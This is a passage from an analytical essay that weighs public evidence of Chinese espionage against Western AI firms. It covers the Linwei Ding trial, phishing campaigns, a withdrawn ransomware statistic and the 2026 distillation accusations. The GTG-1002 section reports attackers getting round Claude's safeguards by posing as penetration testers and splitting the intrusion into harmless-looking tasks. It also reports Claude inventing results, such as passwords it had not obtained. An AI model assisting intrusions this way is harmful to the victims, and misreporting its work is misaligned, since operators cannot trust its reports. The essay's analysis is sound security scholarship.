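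The warnings about espionage held up much better. None of the sceptics had denied that states spy, but Lindsay's argument about absorption gave little reassurance after the OPM theft, because an intelligence service can use a personnel file without manufacturing anything. Policymakers widely called the theft a cyber attack, although *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage* points out that intelligence officials had publicly identified it as espionage. In HuffPost's *Inflated Cybersecurity Threat Escalates US-China Mistrust*, published the same year, Lindsay had written that the United States "appears to be gaining an increasing advantage". It is hard to tell whether he was wrong because outsiders cannot see how much American agencies were taking from China.

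China is not the only capable attacker, as the SolarWinds case showed, but the hacking group Salt Typhoon shows how far Chinese operations now reach. DomainTools, which sells data on internet threats, links the group to China's Ministry of State Security in *Newsletter Number 9, Keep On Movin' Down The Line*, and lists targets in the United States, Britain, Taiwan and the European Union.

Volt Typhoon is the hardest case for the sceptics. Lindsay noted that by 2015 a member of Congress was repeating the 2010 claim that China had laced American infrastructure with logic bombs, still without public evidence. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and CISA announced that the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years and were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. The hackers mostly used valid accounts and tools already on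 the machines, not logic bombs, and their known access dated back only to about 2019. The 2010 claim therefore remains unproven, but something much like it later became true. China's government denies responsibility. The agencies and Microsoft published technical details that other defenders could check, the kind of evidence Brito and Watkins had asked for.

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, found that Chinese intrusions into companies' networks were already declining before September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed not to support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The intrusions that continued were "more focused, calculated, and still successful". FireEye sold protection against such intrusions and had no obvious commercial reason to report a decline, so the security industry does not always exaggerate.

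### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This statistic from the AI debate is worse than any of the loss estimates. Two of the paper's four authors worked with a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity products.

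Their tables show how they got the number. They counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups they called AI-enabled. The 2,272 are all the attacks by eight groups, whether or not anyone used AI in them. The 2,811 are only the 2024 attacks by ten groups in another of the paper's tables, the same eight plus Play and Medusa, and don't cover ransomware as a whole. The 80% is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by the ten. The second table describes all ten as associated with AI, so they could have reported 100% by the same method.

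They also had little evidence that most of the eight groups used AI. For several groups they cited CISA advisories, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, wrote that none of those advisories mentions AI. Their source for a group called Akira was, judging by its title, a prediction about 2025. They did cite research that described a group called FunkSec as powered by AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. They also gave NotPetya and WannaCry, another worm from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both worms used ordinary programming to spread automatically.

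Journalists repeated the figure. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that it "isn't theoretical", and TechRadar used it in the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. In the autumn Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the spread of WannaCry in 2017, said that he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the method. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), MIT Sloan then replaced the paper with a notice that it was being updated. In an editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its own website, the school confirmed that it had removed references to the paper because of the update. Siegel said the main points were that criminals were using AI more and that somebody should find a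 way to measure it, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes Beaumont as saying that the companies that investigate intrusions mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He also said that ransomware using generative AI was "not a thing". Discrediting the 80% figure does not establish that second claim. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to automate much of an espionage campaign.

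### Which lessons apply to AI companies

The number of attacks an AI company says it has blocked is as poor a measure of the danger to its model weights as the Pentagon's count of probes was of the danger to the power grid. The Volt Typhoon disclosures show that governments and companies can publish technical evidence about an intruder without exposing all their sources, so an accusation without such evidence deserves less trust. They also show that basic security matters against states, since the hackers exploited outdated routers and stolen credentials.

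Nobody has confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for most of 2020, and Volt Typhoon went undetected for years.

The failure of past predictions of cyber catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of theft. A government that blacks out an American city risks a war, which may be why none has tried. Stealing files carries far less risk, and states do it routinely. Lawson's findings about recovery do not apply to theft either, because a company cannot take back a copied file the way engineers can restore power.

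### Are stolen weights easier to use than stolen designs?

Lindsay's doubts about absorption apply to designs that a factory has to turn into a product, but model weights are much closer to a finished product.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA models shows how quickly people can put copied weights to use. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had published the architecture and the code for running the models, so someone who stole only the weights of a secret model would have more to work out. A few competent engineers could probably do that, whereas copying a fighter aircraft takes an entire industry.

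A frontier model needs more hardware than a laptop has. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so an operator might use two servers with eight chips apiece. An intelligence agency could easily afford those servers, and they would be enough for a small team of analysts or hackers. Serving millions of customers would take thousands of chips, and at that scale American export controls would be a serious obstacle.

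A stolen model also becomes outdated. The thief can adapt it to new tasks, remove its safeguards or train other models on its outputs, but training a successor requires methods, data and chips that the thief does not get from the weights. If the developer releases a better model every few months, the thief soon falls behind again.

Lindsay's argument is still strong for chip designs, because China has trouble manufacturing the most advanced chips. It is weaker for algorithmic secrets, because several Chinese companies already train large models and their engineers would probably understand a stolen method quickly. Lindsay was writing about industries that the United States dominated, whereas the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the American ones. This narrow gap makes stolen methods easier to use, but it also gives the thief less to gain.

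## What has been disclosed about Chinese state interest in Western AI

A government that could quickly put stolen AI to use has a motive to steal it, but that does not show it has tried. For China, the public evidence comes mainly from one criminal trial, two phishing campaigns, an Anthropic report about attackers who used its model, and a long series of official warnings. Much of the disagreement arises because people use this evidence to support quite different claims.

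### A ladder of claims

The statement that China is stealing Western AI can mean at least five things, each harder to prove than the one above it.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The state wants the technology | Published plans, subsidies, recruitment schemes |
| It tries to get it covertly | Phishing emails or secret approaches to staff, with evidence of who sent them |
| It gains access | An intruder in a company's systems, or an agent on its staff |
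| It takes something | Copied files, or methods that an employee passed on |
| It takes frontier model weights | Records of a transfer, or the stolen model running elsewhere |

Nobody seriously disputes that China's government wants the technology. In 2017 it published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Other governments have similar ambitions, and most ways of pursuing them are legal.

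Each case also needs evidence about who was responsible. An operation is state-directed if a government ordered it, and state-linked if the people behind it merely have a connection to the government through funding, ownership or law. A theft of files by someone who wants to start a company in China may be neither, so even a well-documented theft can be weak evidence about the state's role.

### The trial of Linwei Ding

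Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that from spring 2022 he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He stopped about a year later, having transferred 1,255 documents by the government's count. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

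The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release from January 2026, lists the technology described in the documents: Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list includes no model weights. A Chinese company building a large data centre could probably have learned a good deal from the software, even if it could not manufacture the chips.

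According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer a few months after the uploads began. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document stating that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google ID card to make it look as if he was at the office.

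The evidence about the Chinese state was thinner. In late 2023 Ding applied to a Shanghai talent plan, a government scheme that recruits skilled people to China. He wrote that he would help the country build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two state-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

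Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with 10 for stealing trade secrets, and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. It does not require proof that the government requested the theft. Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this reading of the law, Courthouse News reported. A conviction for economic espionage would therefore not have shown that the Chinese state directed the theft.

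In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said in the Justice Department's press release that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". He called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, mainly because prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of Ding's interest in state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors replied that he had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the government, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage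 by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summed up the ruling by saying the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state". That is fair, but the ruling is narrower than that summary suggests. If prosecutors had charged and argued the December download as a separate theft, the espionage counts might have survived, because the evidence about state bodies came from the same months as the download. The evidence at trial showed that the Chinese state was a possible customer and source of subsidies for Ding, but not that it was his employer.

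Both sides of the wider debate can quote Chhabria. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. But according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he also found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. He exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it did not reflect how serious the theft was.

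The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter of foreign policy. Hess (2026) reported in October, in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, that the government had sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, who is appealing against his conviction. Officials can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury, so the sanctions add no evidence about the state's role in the theft.

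American prosecutors have proved direct Chinese state involvement in attempts to steal technology from other industries. In 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. Prosecutors have not publicly charged a Chinese intelligence officer in any case involving a frontier AI company.

### Phishing emails to AI experts

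Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (May 2024) reported that an email-security company had found a "Chinese-speaking" group sending phishing emails to fewer than 10 people, all connected with one leading American AI organisation. The emails came from a free account, had an AI theme and tried to install a trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer.

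In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group known as SweetSpecter had emailed OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help, and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI said that its filters had stopped the messages sent to work addresses. It described the group as a suspected China-based adversary but did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered the attack.

This is the clearest public example of somebody apparently based in China trying to get into a frontier AI company. The attempt was well within the means of a criminal gang, and nobody but the attackers knows what they would have looked for if one of the attachments had worked. The email-security company thought they might have wanted unpublished information about generative AI.

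*Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), also from the email-security company Proofpoint, describes a later campaign by a group the company calls TA419. In February 2026 the group impersonated a senior Anthropic employee in an email to a policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This is the only email in the report in which the hackers posed as Anthropic staff, though some accounts give the impression that they mainly did so. In July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist.

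Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) explains how the July attack worked. The first email contained no link and asked the target to join an invented AI policy committee or contribute to a Senate report. Anyone who replied received a link to what looked like a shared folder, followed by a fake login window drawn inside the web page. The page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, including the one-time code that normally stops a thief who has only the password. It then tried to capture the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, which would have let the attackers use the account without logging in again.

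KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters report, says the campaign had fewer than 10 targets. Reuters independently identified one of them, Alex Engler, a former White House official who thought the email from "Parker" seemed slightly wrong and checked with others before doing any harm. The report names nobody whose account the hackers entered.

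TA419's choice of targets weakens the case for citing it as evidence of technology theft. The group wrote to people who study regulation, export controls and national strategy, few of whom would have had anything useful for building a model. The company that found the campaign thought it suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* adds that the group had already been targeting think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Many governments spy on other countries' policy debates as part of ordinary espionage.

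The attribution to China rests on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and the match between its targets and Chinese intelligence priorities. Other security companies can check the infrastructure, since the published web addresses leave traces. The targets are weaker evidence, because if analysts conclude that a group is Chinese partly because it is interested in AI policy, they cannot also count that interest as new evidence of what China wants.

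The description also became stronger as journalists repeated it. The company called TA419 "China-aligned", a term for hackers whose activity fits Chinese interests. Headlines used "Chinese hackers" and "Chinese spies" instead. All three descriptions may be accurate, but only "spies" implies that the hackers work for a government.

### Attackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for people it has seen abusing AI (*Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, 2026).

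The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They connected the model to ordinary hacking tools, most of which anyone can download. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made things up, and sometimes reported that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

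The attackers used Claude through accounts, as customers do, and took data from other organisations, but they did not steal the model itself. The case is evidence that a group with probable state backing found Western AI worth using. It may also show why such a group would want its own copy of the weights. Anthropic was able to notice the campaign and ban the accounts because the model was running on its own servers. It could not have done so if the attackers had been running a copy on servers in China.

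Security researchers objected that the report gave them almost nothing to verify. It contained no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file signatures and similar traces that other defenders use to look for the same intruder). It stated with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not explain why. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT-linked ransomware paper, was among those who complained about the missing indicators. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first stated that the AI made thousands of requests per second, to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

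Anthropic had some reasons for withholding detail. Publishing the attackers' exact instructions would have helped imitators, and Anthropic said it had informed the affected organisations and the authorities, who could check its account against their own records. It was also admitting that its product had helped break into other people's networks, which a company is unlikely to invent. None of this explains why it could not give even a general account of its reasons for blaming China. American agencies gave more than that for Volt Typhoon without revealing all their sources. The abuse of Claude is reasonably well supported, but the claim that the Chinese state was involved depends on Anthropic's word until somebody publishes a similar account for GTG-1002.

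### Official warnings and China's denials

Intelligence agencies have evidence that the public does not, and they differ in how much of it they share. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They added that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America, and that as many as 80% of American economic espionage cases as of 2021 involved Chinese entities. The assessment did not describe any specific theft from an AI company. The 80% figure covers only cases that the government chose to pursue, and a similar count in early 2026 would have included Ding's.

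MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has disclosed somewhat more. In July 2022 its head, Ken McCallum, announced that it was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity as in 2018. One of the cases he described was that of a British aviation expert who sold technical information to a company secretly run by Chinese intelligence officers. McCallum did not name the man, so outsiders could not follow up the case, and it did not involve AI.

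In October 2023 McCallum appeared in California with the other domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They warned companies working on AI and other new technologies about Chinese theft, and published security advice for them. McCallum said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The advice is useful against any attacker, but nobody outside the services can check McCallum's figure or tell how many of those people worked on AI.

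The FBI's statement about Ding was easier to test than these warnings because a jury had just heard the evidence. In that statement, a senior official described a state role more confidently than the public evidence allowed. The espionage charge did not require prosecutors to prove that Ding had acted on the Chinese government's behalf, and the judge later found that they had not proved even that he intended to benefit it. This one case does not show that secret assessments are equally unreliable.

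Some of the strongest language comes from people outside the agencies. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, told a House committee about China's "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities". Such testimony is best read as advocacy, even though it appears beside official documents on a congressional website.

China's government has long denied carrying out cyber-espionage, and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese networks. Its general denials deserve little weight either way, since they are no easier to check than the warnings and are sometimes hard to believe. Beijing called the charges against Xu Yanjun a fabrication, but a jury convicted him. In Ding's case, however, a court found no proof of the state involvement that American officials had alleged.

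### Has anyone shown that China took frontier weights?

The cases differ both in how far the attackers got and in how well outsiders can judge who was behind them.

| Case | Furthest step shown | Evidence of a state role | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Taking: files on chips and data centres | Late interest in state money and state partners; the judge found no proof of intent at the time of the thefts | Anyone, from the trial record |
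| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Trying: emails to OpenAI staff | Language and malware; no public evidence of orders | Other security companies, in part |
| TA419, 2025–26 | Trying: emails to policy experts | Malware, infrastructure and choice of targets | Other security companies, in part; Reuters traced one target |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Using Claude through accounts to enter other organisations | "High confidence", with no published reasons | Anthropic, the victims and the authorities |

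None of these cases involves model weights, and no public evidence shows that China has taken a frontier model's weights. The 2026 distillation accusations do not concern weights either. Arnold's view that Chinese services probably already had access to some weights was an inference about what capable spies would have managed by then.

Public evidence indicates that the Chinese state wants Western AI, and that hackers who probably serve it have tried to get into the accounts of people who work on AI. It also shows that an employee was able to take valuable secrets out of Google for a year. It does not yet show that the state itself has gotten inside a frontier AI company. How reassuring that is depends on how many intrusions companies detect and disclose.

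### Jacob Coxon's 90%

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, alleged that China already had spies at both companies. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, and had resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the dangers of AI. He made the allegation in a podcast interview with the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David, who asked how sure he was. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives his answer as "90% sure".

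He gave little basis for his claim. According to the news site Infobae, he said that people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, but he insisted that the matter was serious. He named no suspect and offered no evidence of a particular incident. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible.

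Coxon could still be right. Participants in RAND's workshop on algorithmic secrets worried most about human intelligence, and Chinese agencies have recruited insiders in other industries. It would be surprising if they had never tried to do so at such valuable companies. But his 90% is better understood as an informed guess than as testimony, because a pre-training researcher would not normally see the results of counterintelligence investigations, and office talk may come from the same official warnings everyone else has read.

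He had more direct knowledge of how the companies treat their staff. He complained that they did not run background checks on people working on what might become a superweapon. Companies could confirm or refute this by publishing their procedures. His complaint does not fit easily with a June 2024 *Financial Times* report, which named Google and OpenAI among the companies that had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage.

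Triolo's objection is strongest when one considers how listeners might apply the claim to individuals. Suppose that a hypothetical company has *n* employees, and that each independently has a probability *q* of being a spy. The chance that there is at least one spy is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 3,000 employees, this probability reaches 90% when *q* is about 1 in 1,300. Coxon could therefore be right about the company even though a randomly chosen colleague would have a more than 99.9% chance of being innocent. Even if only Chinese nationals could be spies, and the company employed 1,000 of them, each would have about a 1 in 435 chance of being one, so a manager who suspected them all would be wrong about nearly all of them.

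Press coverage made this mistake easier. After reporting the accusation, Antena 3 stated that almost 40% of employees in American AI laboratories are Chinese. The figure comes from MacroPolo, a think tank, which found that researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, compared with 37% for Americans. Like the 80,000 Hours figure, it is based on where researchers took their first degrees, and it is not a count of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

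Coxon rejected judging people by nationality. When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider Chen a spy and did not want a witch hunt. He still expected that the United States would probably ban Chinese citizens from this work, which he found sad because they were his friends. He asked for stricter vetting of staff but admitted that he was no expert in how to do it. Vetting might catch someone with a hidden link to an intelligence service, but it would probably not have caught Ding in 2019, three years before his first known upload. Limits on what any employee can copy would have had a better chance of stopping him.

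## Is copying a model's outputs state theft?

Anyone who distils a model uses it as a customer does, so vetting staff or isolating a data centre would not stop them. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese AI developers of doing this on a huge scale, and many of them called it theft by China. The evidence that it happened is fairly strong, although most of it comes from the companies making the accusation. It is harder to justify calling it theft or attributing it to the Chinese state rather than to the developers.

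### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traced the method to Google researchers who used it in 2015 on image and speech recognition models. Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She pointed out that AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models.

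The 2015 method trained the student to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its text, so they train the student to reproduce that. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

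where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token. The total is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. Nothing in the formula requires access to the teacher's weights.

The Straits Times describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. o1's answers only improved a model that Alibaba had already built.

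Developers can also use the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude this way for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It said DeepSeek also prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is valuable training material because it shows the steps as well as the result, so companies often hide it from customers.

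Someone who copies a model's outputs gets training examples or scores but cannot run the model itself, and still needs a base model, chips and engineers. Toner concluded that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot take a whole model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted much the same limit in his April memo. Asia Times quotes him as writing that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

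One advantage of distillation over a single theft of the weights is that the distiller can return for each new version. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The accusations of 2026

| Month | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
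| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Continuing attempts to distil American models by disguised methods |
| April | White House science office | Unnamed entities "principally based in China" | Coordinated campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | The largest distillation campaign against Claude |
| September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens extracted since 2024 |
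| September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot | The core of a campaign involving more than 15,000 users |

The companies in Anthropic's February total differed widely in scale. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is usually named first in coverage of the case. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people were distilling.

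Anthropic gave better reasons for these attributions than for blaming the Chinese state for the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. It said that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

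OpenAI made its accusation in a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China, which Defense One (2026) quotes. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs and hid their access behind other companies' routing services. A House committee report then called the conduct "state-adjacent".

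Kratsios named no companies in the April memo, but a State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions and create a public list of those responsible, Just Security reported. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

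The September warning from the NSA, the FBI and CISA was more detailed. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and described a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had acquired by distillation.

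OpenAI's accusation against people linked to Moonshot followed on 30 September. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) presents it in the context of rising tension between Washington and Beijing over AI. Later claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relied largely on anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody had published server logs, account records or training data to support the claims.

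### The answers from China

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK, but none of the six companies in the September warning answered requests for comment. China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", as Lawfare reported, and the foreign ministry called the September ones "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

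The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It called the accusations baseless, but most of its statement defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, which is not quite a denial that the six companies did it. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models.

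The comparison is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to reuse, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models unless they have permission or an exception applies. The ministry called some of the American companies' terms unfair, particularly those that exclude whole regions. That may be a reasonable trade complaint, but it does not entitle a customer to use a false identity.

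### How much did the companies gain?

Only a Chinese model's developer could measure how much the model gained from American outputs, by comparing it with an otherwise identical one trained without them. Similar answers from two models prove little about copying, because text written by American models is all over the internet and can enter anyone's training data.

The volume of traffic is a poor guide to how much a developer gained by copying. If the exchanges in Anthropic's February count averaged 1,000 tokens each (a hypothetical figure), they would contain about 16 billion tokens, far less than the trillions of words developers use in the first stage of training. But there were nearly 1,500 times as many exchanges as examples the Shanghai researchers used, so they could still make a large difference in later stages, depending on which answers a developer kept.

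Some of the traffic may not have been for training. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a later report in which Anthropic said Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude in ten days, while the customers believed the answers came from Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic said DeepSeek did something similar and was responsible for 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times its total in the February announcement. A company could keep such answers as training data, but it could also just be using them to sell a better product under its own name.

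Estimates of how much distillation helped therefore vary widely. The three agencies wrote that it formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. The public evidence fits her view better, since it shows extensive copying but not how much the companies gained from it.

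Anthropic also argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls on chips have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. This may be right, but it makes the case for the controls hard to refute, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up.

A better test would be whether the Chinese companies' models improve more slowly when distillation gets harder, as they should if distillation is the core of their strategy. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. But DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's models instead, so the test would not be clean.

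### Is it theft?

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support. According to Toner, the three leading American companies all concluded that the distillers had violated their terms of service. But many customers break terms of service, and the usual consequence is a closed account or a lawsuit.

Fraud better describes what set these campaigns apart. The companies allegedly used false accounts and disguised where requests came from. They apparently paid for at least some of the answers, since Anthropic noticed shared payment methods among DeepSeek's accounts. The deception was therefore about who was buying and why. Just Security suggested that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, might fit this conduct better than trade secret law. But American courts have been reluctant to treat a breach of a website's terms as hacking by itself.

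Trade secret theft requires that the information was secret and that someone obtained it by improper means. American law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. The ordinary answers that Anthropic sells to millions of people are hardly secret. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate because companies withhold it, and lying to obtain it could count as improper means. Toner thought a company that recreated a competitor's training data might also have acquired a trade secret improperly. Just Security favours sanctions but called it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

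The US imposed the sanctions connected with Linwei Ding under a 2023 law against trade secret theft, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But the sanctions followed a jury's verdict that he had stolen internal documents, and no court has made a comparable finding about distillation.

American officials have acknowledged that distillation itself is lawful. In July Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning covert, large-scale distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", according to Axios. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions against companies that "cross the line into IP theft", but neither he nor Kratsios defined that line in these remarks.

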